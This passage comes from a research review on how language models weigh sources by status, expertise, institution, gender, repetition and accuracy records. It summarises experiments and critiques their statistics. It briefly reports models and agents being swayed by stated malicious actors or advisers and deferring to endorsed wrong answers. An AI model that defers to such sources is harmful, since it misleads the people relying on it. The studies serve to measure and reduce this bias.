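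Mammen and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that of Joswin and colleagues, also had some success with an averaged direction. They wrote correct answers in the styles of a professor and a high-school student, without titles, and averaged the difference in activations. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this direction in the middle layers brought accuracy back toward its original level. This result suggests a link between expert titles and expert-sounding prose, although the two styles also differ in formality and precision.

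Kumar and Chopra chose the layers behind the 64 to 78 point reductions partly for their large effects, although a check on new questions gave similar results in three of the four families they examined and a smaller drop in OLMo-2. Removing a direction fitted to both right and wrong endorsements reduced compliance by only 16 to 38 points in the same three families. Neither direction isolates authority, because each comes from comparing prompts with and without an endorsement. In Gemma-4, the direction tracked the presence of an endorsement, but removing the direction barely changed the answers. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the models could still learn from a correct source after the removal.

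The better evidence about authority comes from a direction in the models' activations, fitted to the difference between the source and the user with the part common to both removed. Shifting the activations toward the user closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap in compliance, and shifting them toward the source increased compliance with the user. The wording of the prompt stayed the same, so these models use information about who made a claim separately from the claim itself.

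This result also weakens an argument in Wang and colleagues' paper. They found that users with different levels of expertise produced very similar activations and concluded that models do not encode a user's expertise. But Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical), and removing each one had clearly different effects, which suggests that a small difference in activations can matter a good deal.

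### Titles from unrelated fields

All of this concerns experts in the subject of the question or sources that someone has supposedly verified. A test of status generalization would need to use irrelevant titles, for example by having a senior lawyer and a law student give opinions on a medical question. Very few experiments do this.

Seo and colleagues come closest to testing whether models give weight to expertise from an unrelated field. In one of their prompts, the user says, "I am an expert in a different area but I think the answer is", followed by a right or wrong answer. This user had about as much influence as a user with expertise in the area or one with none. The result offers no support for status generalization, but it is a weak test, because even relevant expertise had no effect when users claimed it. The user also states that the expertise is in another area, and people too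 should give a title less weight once they learn it is irrelevant to the task. The experiment did not include a third-party expert from a different field.

Wang and colleagues may have accidentally run a better test of status generalization. Joswin and colleagues write that Wang and colleagues' experiment matched experts with questions at random, so someone in machine learning might answer a question about biology. Wang and colleagues' description is ambiguous, but their examples include experts in quantum computing and computational linguistics, which are not among the subjects in their question set. If the fields often didn't match, the greater influence of advanced experts in the third person would be some evidence of status generalization. Separating matched from unmatched questions in the existing data would settle this.

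General fame may also affect a model's judgment. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that a model's assessments of business models shifted by 12 to 13 percentage points when the backer named in the prompt was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk rather than an unknown person called Saeid Kazemi. The paper describes this as a halo effect from irrelevant prestige, but a successful investor's support is relevant to the quality of a business. The comparison also used only one unknown name, so something else about that name could have caused the shift.

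When a person already has relevant expertise, extra prestige doesn't always have much effect on models' judgments. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), the prestige of an expert witness's credentials changed models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points among people. The models' ratings ranged from 3 to 9, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

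The missing experiment is to attach legal titles to medical questions and medical titles to legal ones. It would be easy to run because Mammen and colleagues already have titles at four levels in three fields. If models weighed status as people do in Berger's formula, the difference between a senior lawyer and a law student on a medical question should be roughly a quarter of the difference between a physician and a medical student. If models responded only to relevant expertise, the difference between the lawyer and the law student should be close to zero. A senior lawyer may still know a little more medicine than a law student, so a second version should ask about invented facts that neither could know.

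## Institutions, gender and other social attributes of a source

Schuster and colleagues' invented facts can be used to test the effects of a source's gender, age, type of institution and irrelevant titles. They tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

### Registries, newspapers and strangers

All 13 models preferred a table from an invented government agency, newspaper, individual or social media account to one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 models preferred both kinds of institution, government agencies and newspapers, to individuals and social media accounts. When Schuster and colleagues combined the 13 models' rankings as if they were ballots in an election, government agencies came first and newspapers second.

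Much of this order may be reasonable. In a dispute about a person, the agency might be a civil registry, which records births, and the other source an account called @GrantedMortal7505. The registry has higher status, but it also has better access to the answer. Because the registry is invented, nobody can say how often it is right, or how much of the preference for it goes beyond what its accuracy would justify. A fairer test would use a question outside the registry's work, such as who painted a picture.

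When Schuster and colleagues added circulation figures to newspapers and follower counts to social media accounts, all the models tended to side with the more popular source. A large newspaper might employ better fact-checkers, but a user with half a million followers is hardly more likely than one with fifty to know a stranger's date of birth. Popularity therefore seems to act as a status cue in its own right.

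### Titles, gender and age

In some pairs of individuals, one had "Dr.", "Prof." or "PhD" attached to the name and the other had "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms." In others, a marker showed each person's gender or age. These differences had weak effects. The table compares the direction of these effects with the human findings Schuster and colleagues cite.

| Contrast | Most models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Academic title or none | Slightly favour the title | Find titled people more credible |
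| Woman or man | Slightly favour the woman | Find men more credible |
| Older or younger person | Slightly favour the older | Mixed results |
| Local or distant newspaper | Slightly favour the local one | Trust local news more (US adults) |
| Username like a real name, or an invented one | No consistent preference | Find real-looking names more credible |

The result for titles is some evidence of status generalization. Most models slightly favored the person with a doctorate, even though a doctorate in an unstated subject has no bearing on a birthday. The rival's name had "Mr." or "Ms." in front of it, so the effect can't be due only to a longer name.

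The gender result is the opposite of the slight advantage for men's claims that we would expect if models had absorbed the belief that men are more competent. But the human studies in this comparison concern newscasters and scientists, and people might treat two strangers' claims about a birthday differently. Foschi's experiments found very little effect of gender among students, so a weak effect in models could resemble what people would do.

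A model's stated opinion about age can also differ sharply from its choices. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B were the only models to side with younger people over older ones in the conflicts, and both reversed that preference when asked directly who was more credible. This difference between opinions and choices may reconcile Schuster and colleagues' weak effects with *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), which reports that demographic traits affected models' expressions of trust more strongly and more systematically than they affected people's. Expressions of trust are closer to stated opinions than to choices between claims, and stated preferences are usually stronger than the preferences models show in their choices.

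### Repeating a claim

A low-ranking source can overcome its disadvantage by having its claim appear twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts, the strongest against the weakest type of source, in three ways:

- Two accounts agreed, and the prompt gave each its own copy of the table.
- Two accounts agreed, but the prompt gave their table once, with both names above it.
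- A single account's table appeared twice.

Two separate copies of the table shifted the models' preference by an average of 33.9 percentage points, and every model then favoured social media over the government. When a single table carried both account names, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government. Repeating one account's table shifted their preference by 30.0 points.

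A second copy of a claim from the same source swayed the models about five times as much as a second named source, although only the second source, if independent, adds evidence. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect: they rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. They didn't run their own test on people, so we can't say whether the models are more susceptible than people.

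Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, which means that they trained it further on a narrow task. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, read prompts without repetition. A second copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's answer probabilities on two kinds of prompt. The quantity that training reduced was

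*L* = 0.2 *D*(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 *D*(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second teaches the student to answer as though nothing had appeared twice.

The training examples used newspapers and individuals, and the tests used government agencies and social media accounts. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training worked fairly well on these new sources:

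| Contrast | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government or no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government or social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first contrast, the model kept about 73 per cent of its preference for the government. In the second, that preference nearly tripled, so the training made the model more deferential to an institution as well as less sensitive to repetition. The training also narrowed the difference between the model's responses to one table with two names and to two separate tables. That is an improvement if the copies share an origin, but a model that ignores independent reports discards evidence.

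### Named outlets, journals and shops

Using invented sources keeps real reputations out of an experiment, which is useful but omits much of what status means in practice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose the better of two news stories, research papers or products that had the same content but were attributed to different real sources. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed on the ranking of sources, while the smallest had weak preferences.

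Some of these preferences depended on the subject. Models chose papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97 per cent of comparisons for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. A specific status characteristic should work this way, with a reputation counting only where it is relevant.

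There were exceptions. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, ranked highly in every field, although it publishes in most of them. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were either responding to general prestige or unfamiliar with the conference, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

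None of this is clearly a mistake. In the news test, the models had to choose the story with higher journalistic standards. When two stories have the same content, only the outlets' names give any indication of which was checked more carefully. A more natural test used articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices followed the names. The models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so the larger models' preference for such outlets came partly from the names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect.

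Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. But in *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests, then selected items from the results. To compare sources fairly, Song and colleagues matched items that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position.

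All 12 models favoured Walmart over an average source, by 11 to 25 percentage points. Ten favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia, although both sites sell hotel rooms. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Song and colleagues also tested pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the model selected just one item, it chose the worse one 68 per cent of the time if that item came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source. It chose the worse item 2 per cent of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19 per cent of the time when both sources were neutral.

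These numbers probably overstate the effect of the source's name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to decide which sources were favoured and to calculate the 68 per cent, so anything else attractive about a site's listings, such as fuller descriptions, would affect both. Their relabelling experiment is better evidence because it kept each item's title and content and changed only the information that identified the source. In every model and every domain, items did better with a favoured source's label. Choosing a shop isn't quite the same as believing a claim, but the result suggests that source preferences aren't limited to older models.

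### University prestige in peer review

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method economists use to study discrimination, in which employers receive matching CVs under different names. In the study, authors took the place of job applicants, and GPT-4o-mini played both a journal editor and a specialist reviewer.

The experiment used ten papers from *PNAS*. The model identified who had written six of them, so Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer did. They then attached 40 invented names that signalled gender and race, and four real universities. Two were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and two were less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. They ran each of five prompts 50 times on every combination of paper, name and university, which gave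 80,000 assessments per prompt, plus 500 with no author. The prompts asked for two scores, two decisions and a set of comments, and produced 402,500 assessments in total.

The table shows the main differences between otherwise identical submissions. The scores ran from 1 to 100.

| Outcome | Less prestigious university | Woman, compared with a man | Black author, compared with a white one |
|---|---|---|---|
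| Editor's score | −1.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Reviewer's score | −0.6% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Editor rejects | +0.02 points | 0.00 points | 0.00 points |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | +0.5 points | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |

Prestige had the largest effect on scores, but it was less than one point on the scale. The editor penalized the less prestigious universities in the physical, biological and social sciences, and the penalty remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effects of gender and race were mostly smaller. Differences this small would rarely change the decision on a strong paper, though they might matter for a borderline one.

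The results for rejection are much less secure. Prestige changed the reviewer's recommendations by half a point, with a p-value of .045, which is not significant after the correction. The editor rejected about 10 per cent of submissions, all in the biological sciences, and the rate hardly varied with the author. The most likely explanation is that the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and never rejected the others, so the author's identity could make almost no difference.

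Howell and colleagues also emphasise that naming any author cut the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 points, or about a quarter. That figure relies on the 500 anonymous assessments, about 41 of which were rejections. A sample that small gives a standard error of roughly one point, so the drop is less than two standard errors. The published standard error is only 0.35 points, apparently because the calculation grouped responses by author name and so treated all the anonymous ones as one group.

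The difference between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 points less favourable to women at the two less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this result remained significant after correction. The reviewer's scores showed a similar pattern, with a difference of 0.6 per cent. Women did slightly worse than men at the less prestigious universities and slightly better at Harvard and Stanford, but neither gap was significant on its own after correction.

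This doesn't match how people combine status in Berger's formula. If gender and university are both diffuse characteristics irrelevant to the task, the formula gives a man at Harvard an expectation of +0.405 and a woman there 0. At Bridgewater State, the man gets 0 and the woman −0.405. The formula thus predicts the same disadvantage for women at both universities, but the model's gap changed direction between them.

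Howell and colleagues call the prestige effect a bias because the text was identical, so the university added no information about the work. This is true in the experiment, because they assigned universities at random, but GPT-4o-mini had no information about the assignment. A reviewer can't check from the text alone whether the authors collected their data carefully, and might reasonably take a small hint from a laboratory's reputation. The results show that prestige has an effect, but not that the effect is too large.

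Like the model, human peer reviewers favour researchers from prestigious institutions. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at the *American Economic Review* in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for people from top-ranked institutions. They also cite a study of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women, similar to the model's overall result. No human reviewers assessed the same ten papers, so we don't know whether the model gives prestige more weight than they would.

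### What the model expects of a Harvard professor

To find out what a language model associates with these authors, Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano to invent 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. Their estimates imply that the CVs gave authors at the less prestigious universities about 63 per cent fewer publications and 74 per cent fewer citations. These authors were also far less likely to have tenure, a permanent academic post, although in reality tenure is more common at institutions that do less research.

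The invented women had about 17 per cent fewer publications than the men. The model gave tenure to 31 per cent of the women and 55 per cent of the men, a wider gap than among full-time American faculty, where 41 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men had tenure.

These CVs resemble performance expectations because they present each author as more or less capable before anyone reads a paper. The association between prestige and achievement could explain the lower scores. But it would also predict a clear penalty for women, and the reviews showed almost none. Either expectations affect judgments less for gender, or the CVs don't reliably indicate how a model reviews papers. The CVs and the reviews also came from different models, so the explanation is tentative.

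### Bias below the final score

GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, and Howell and colleagues collected their data by February 2025. *Justice in Judgment* (2025), a second audit by Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, tested nine models on machine learning papers. The models consistently favored highly ranked institutions, while gender had smaller effects that varied by model. Seniority and publication history also raised the ratings. GPT-4o-mini was one of the nine, so this audit extends the evidence to more models but does less to bring it up to date. Song and colleagues tested newer models but did not vary the authors' universities.

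Macharla Vasu and colleagues found bias that did not show in the printed ratings. It appeared in what they call soft ratings, which average the possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Suppose a model gives a paper 6 out of 10 whichever university appears on it. With a prestigious university, the probabilities of 5, 6 and 7 might be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and with an obscure one 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The printed ratings are the same, but the soft ratings are 6.2 and 5.8.

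They suggest that training after pretraining may have changed what models print without fully changing the underlying preference. That could be true, but rounding produces the same pattern, because a printed rating doesn't show a preference too small to move it to the next whole number, even if nobody trained the model to be fair. Soft ratings are a more sensitive measure of bias, but they can't show on their own that training concealed it.

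### Human and machine authors

A source's status can also depend on whether it is a person or a machine. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) added authorship labels to documents and asked models to cite the ones that supported their answers. The models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written them.

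Without labels, models may prefer machine-written text to human-written text, as they did in earlier research cited by Schuster and colleagues. A model could therefore prefer both machine-written prose and the label "human", and an experiment has to vary the writing and the label separately to detect this.

The user is another human source. According to Schuster and colleagues, Yuxuan Li and colleagues found in 2025 that models preferred information from the user when it conflicted with an external knowledge base. But the user differs from a knowledge base in more than being human, since the user is also the person the model is trying to help. Schuster and colleagues used a simpler comparison, labelling their two tables "User" and "AI Assistant". Smaller models mostly chose the assistant's version and larger ones the user's, but models in the Gemma family always chose the user's.

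Expertise seems to matter more than being human. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, language models' preference for people over other models depended on the people being called experts, and it grew when more experts agreed.

Models are also inconsistent in how they treat human experts and algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw how both had performed and had to pick one to make a prediction, they tended to pick the algorithm, even if the expert had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this. The main data date from mid-2024, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model will follow human experts' advice just because it rates them as more trustworthy.

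### Believing women and blaming men

Research on gender in language models often concerns whom a model blames or protects rather than whom it believes. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 accounts of bad behaviour, each told by the person at fault, with one version narrated by a man and one by a woman. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, responded with advice. Gemini 3 Pro also scored the language of all the replies, including its own, but the gender gaps were nearly the same when GPT-5.4 did the scoring.

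In conflicts between partners, the replies put the full blame on male narrators about 23 percentage points more often than on female narrators. In public disputes, the gap was 6 points. The smaller gap is the cleaner estimate of the effect of the narrator's gender, because the accounts of public disputes did not state the other person's gender. In the accounts about couples, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the victim from a woman to a man.

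Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 to 7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.5 for abusing a woman and 7 for abusing a man, while GPT-5.5 averaged 1.0 and 6.1. DeepSeek V4-Flash gave 7 every time, and two other models always gave 1. Several models thus followed the human tendency to protect women from harm.

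These results don't show whose account of a disputed fact a model would accept. The narrators in Si and colleagues' experiment admit what they did, so the model doesn't have to judge whether they are telling the truth. A model could be more protective of women and still consider them less competent, as people can. Schuster and colleagues found a slight preference for women's claims, which is better evidence about whom models believe, even though the effect is much smaller.

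### Stated views of gender and their use

A model can generate text condemning the use of gender as evidence and still use gender that way. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Given no other information, GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 73 per cent, and Claude's was 67 per cent.

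In a second experiment, the models made the same kind of estimate about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read about a fictional Person X, who learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just this statement was, from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1. People who completed the same tasks in a 2019 study gave median ratings of 3 to 4.

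Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender in their estimates. The charge fits the people better than the models. In almost every trial of the hospital experiment, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, so Bayes' rule gives both the man and the woman a probability of 1 of being a doctor, whatever the starting estimates. Person X is therefore wrong by the models' estimates, and the models can reject the statement without contradicting themselves. Most people estimated that some nurses perform surgery, which makes Person X right by their estimates.

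A fairer test would have Person X say, before anyone mentioned surgery, that the man was more likely to be the doctor, as the models themselves had said. If they still condemned the statement, what they say about gender would clearly differ from how they use it. The difference can depend on the task, as GPT-4.1-nano's invented CVs and GPT-4o-mini's reviews show. Asking a model to invent a career brings out an association between gender and achievement that asking it to assess a paper mostly doesn't.

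### Whether training has corrected gender but not prestige

Howell and colleagues suggest that gender and prestige have different effects because developers work to remove gender and racial bias after pretraining but have not trained models to ignore institutional prestige, such as a Harvard affiliation. If so, effects of gender should be small, inconsistent or reversed, while effects of prestige should remain.

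Several findings fit the idea that training has countered bias against some social groups but left prestige alone. Models slightly favoured women's claims over men's in Schuster and colleagues' tests of conflicting claims, and Howell and colleagues cite a hiring audit in which models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. *Justice in Judgment* reports that models sometimes favoured authors from under-represented groups, which looks like overcorrection. However, it also reports that models sometimes favoured authors from lower-ranked institutions, which fits this idea less well.

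Post-training can change how a model treats men and women. Si and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 and found that the instruction-tuned ones often used harsher language about men than the base model, which had only been pretrained. This finding concerns blame, so it isn't evidence that base models disbelieve women. Post-training can also change preferences among institutions. Khan and colleagues found markedly different source preferences in two models built from the same Llama base.

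Gender might matter less than prestige for simpler reasons than developers training models to correct gender bias. "Harvard University" is a much stronger signal of achievement than the first name Katie. If human reviewers show no systematic bias against women, a model that learned from their writing would have little bias to correct. Correction also doesn't easily explain why academic titles had about as little effect as gender in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, since developers have no obvious reason to train models to give a doctorate less weight.

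To test the explanation, a researcher would run the same conflicts on a base model and on the finished model that developers made from it. Base models can take Schuster and colleagues' test because it needs only the probability of an answer letter. Let *g* be the log-odds by which a model favours a man's claim over a woman's, and *p* the log-odds by which it favours a claim from a prestigious university over one from an obscure university. The selective correction is

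*C* = (*g*_base − *g*_final) − (*p*_base − *p*_final).

If the base model favours men by 0.4 and prestige by 0.6, and the finished model favours men by 0 and prestige by 0.6, then *C* is 0.4 and the explanation holds. If *g* is already near zero in the base model, later training had almost no gender preference to correct. Comparing versions of the model saved after instruction tuning and after preference training would show which stage caused the change.

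Even a large *C* would not show whether training had weakened the association or only taught the model to avoid obvious signs of it. Researchers could test this by revealing gender less conspicuously, through a pronoun in the middle of a long document instead of an "(F)" beside the source's name. If the preference for men returned, training would have corrected only the cases that look like a test of bias.

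## Whether a record of accuracy outweighs the label

A prestigious name is a rough guide to accuracy, and a track record is a much better one. If a model learns that the deckhand's sailing times have proved correct far more often than the professor's, it has little reason to give weight to the title. Expectation states theory predicts that people will still give it a little. In Berger's formula, with track records treated as before, a better record alone gives an advantage of 1.08, and a higher but irrelevant title alone gives 0.46. A source with the better record but the lower title keeps an advantage of 0.62, so the title reduces the record's advantage by about two fifths.

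A reader who cared only about accuracy would give no weight to a source's title once both sources had long track records. Several models don't use the track records, even though they can identify the more accurate source.

### Exchanging two track records

Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 short scenarios with conflicting evidence and put 48 questions about each to 13 models. In one scenario, one source reports that a reference binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. In eight earlier cases, a trusted check later showed that the first source was right seven times and the second four times. The model chooses the cabinet that the evidence supports better. A second prompt gives the better record to the other source and changes nothing else, so a model that relies on the record should now choose the other cabinet. In a separate conversation, the model states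 which source had the better record.

The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The third column gives the effect of exchanging the records, in percentage points. The last three columns come from companion tests on the same models and show how much a claim gained when two reports came from separate observations rather than a single one, when a report described a time after an earlier trusted record rather than before it, and when the claim came first in the prompt.

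| Model | Identifies better source (%) | Records exchanged | Separate observations | Later event | Placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
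| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

The models that ignored the records could nearly always identify the better source, and they still responded to other features. GPT-5.4 relied heavily on whether reports were independent and on when the events happened, which are both good reasons to believe a claim. Qwen3.5-27B also responded to timing, but it favoured whatever came later in the prompt by almost as much, and position in the prompt is not a reason to believe a claim. The newer Qwen3.8-27B did no better, with the smallest effect in the table.

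These preferences show what else the models respond to, but they cannot explain which cabinet a model chose in the exchange test, because both reports there had the same timing and each came from its own observation.

It is also unclear whether a small effect is a mistake. If nothing else distinguished the claims, a model would do best to always follow the source with the better record of accuracy, and the effect would be 100 points. But Zhang and colleagues' general prompt format includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, four hours before the time in question. If that location matched one source's claim, a model might reasonably side with that source whatever the two sources' records of accuracy. A source that is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds on its claim by seven, so to side against it, the model would have to think the binder was more than seven times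 as likely to have stayed put as to have moved. The exchange test also used reports in which part of the binder's identifier was missing, which makes even a good source less convincing. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat neither answer as correct.

The recognition scores also obscure some differences between models. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 recognised the tie at least 99 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 32 per cent, GPT-5.4 4 per cent and Qwen3.8-27B almost never. The models that used the records most therefore also read them best. Poor reading can't fully explain the neglect of the records, because GPT-5.4 gave the right number of correct reports 95 per cent of the time when asked directly about a single source. Restating the records in the prompt increased their effect in two Qwen models, so the neglect isn't fixed.

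### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of labels more finely by adding a professor's, a friend's or a dog's opinion to 800 multiple-choice questions. Their three reasoning models had only two to three billion parameters. The professor's opinion raised the log-odds of the endorsed answer by an average of 3.86 in Qwen 3.5 and 3.42 in Gemma 4. The dog's opinion raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend's had nearly the same effect.

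The odds were therefore about four times as high with a professor's endorsement as with a dog's. The friend's result is harder to defend, because almost any friend knows more about school and university subjects than a dog does. In one reasoning trace, SmolLM3 concluded, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." These models seem to have distinguished the professor from everyone else without ranking the others by likely competence.

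For question *q*, endorsed option *i* and source *s*, Guo and colleagues write their split between source and question as

Δ(*q*, *i*, *s*) = α_*s* + η(*q*, *i*).

The first term, α, depends only on the source. The second, η, is the model's openness to that suggestion on that question, and it averages zero. Suppose α is 3.9 for the professor and 2.4 for the dog. On a question where η is −1, the professor shifts the log-odds by 2.9 and the dog by 1.4. Where η is +1, the shifts are 4.9 and 3.4, so the professor's advantage is 1.5 in both cases.

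The model also assumes that an endorsement changes the odds of the endorsed option and leaves the other options in the same proportions to one another. If the options start at probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and an endorsement of the third multiplies its odds by four, the third option rises to 0.50. The others fall to 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06, still in the ratio 4 to 3 to 1.

To test this, Guo and colleagues hid one source's results for each question, estimated the question's openness to suggestion (η) from the other two sources, and predicted the hidden answers. The error was about a quarter to a third of the error from using the source's average effect alone. Openness to suggestion varies so much between questions that researchers who compare a professor on one set of questions with a student on another could easily mistake a difference in questions for a difference in status.

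### Sources declared to be inaccurate

Guo and colleagues also tested two models on 200 questions each, replacing the label with a stated accuracy. The prompt described an "independent predictor" that was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. The justified shifts in the table come from the formula given earlier.

| Stated accuracy | Justified shift | Qwen | Gemma | Excess, Qwen | Excess, Gemma |
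|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 4.37 | 3.36 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 | 1.10 | −0.52 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 | −0.05 | −2.13 |

Both models moved toward the option the predictor named even when its accuracy was 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, or zero. As accuracy rises from 5 to 95 per cent, the justified shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma responded to nearly all predictors alike, so it gave far too much weight to the worst ones and too little to the best.

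The models could move away from an option when the prompt explicitly said that a source rejected it. When a professor thought that the answer was *not* a certain option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models evidently did not infer that an endorsement from a source with very low accuracy counts against an answer. Even "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the endorsed option by about 0.44 in both models, although the dog raised them much more.

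Because the models were so small, these results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Sol would treat a stated percentage. Larger models would probably do the arithmetic better, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 27-billion-parameter Qwen models shows that size alone does not make a model use a record of accuracy.

### Misjudging a source or ignoring the judgment

A model may rely on the wrong source because it misjudged how reliable the sources are, or because it judged them correctly but didn't use that judgment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a news site had given another figure, between one-third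 and three times the true value, and asked again. The 132 sites were real, and their reliability was measured by a composite of expert ratings.

The size of a model's revision had almost no relation to the site's reliability, with an overall rank correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the site's popularity. When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites on the same question with the same degree of error, the more reliable site produced the larger revision in 51 or 52 per cent of cases, barely above chance. Newer models, the most recent being GPT-5, and larger models were better at accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

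In another version, the models rated each site's reliability before revising their answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts' ratings, so they misjudged many sites but did well above chance. The size of their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the experts'. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models both misjudge reliability and fail to fully follow their own ratings, since 0.46 is well below 1.

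That conclusion is probably right, but the second failure is hard to measure with this figure. Even an ideal reader would not score 1, because the size of a revision also depends on the question. A wrong belief about a country's income leaves room for a much larger change than a wrong belief about a percentage. However, asking a model for a rating just before it answers encourages it to use the rating, so 0.46 may exaggerate how much models use such judgments when they are not asked for them. Zhang and colleagues' design is better for this purpose. The prompt states each source's record, so a model that names the better source and then ignores it has judged the sources correctly but failed to use that judgment.

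Agents that take advice show a similar gap. In *Under the Influence* (2026), AI agents rated the value of advised actions on a scale from −1 to 1. Actions proposed by a helpful adviser averaged 0.54, and those proposed by a malicious adviser averaged −0.47. The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked, but advisers could still sway them in either direction.

### Impossible statistics

The way a source writes can also make it look competent. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four people offered conflicting estimates, and asked for a single figure. Depending on the version, one of the four, an analyst, gave only a number, described a sound method, or described the method and added statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible. In a customer retention scenario, for example, the analyst reported a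 95 per cent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 per cent for 2,400 customers, when sampling error alone would make the interval about 3.5 points wide.

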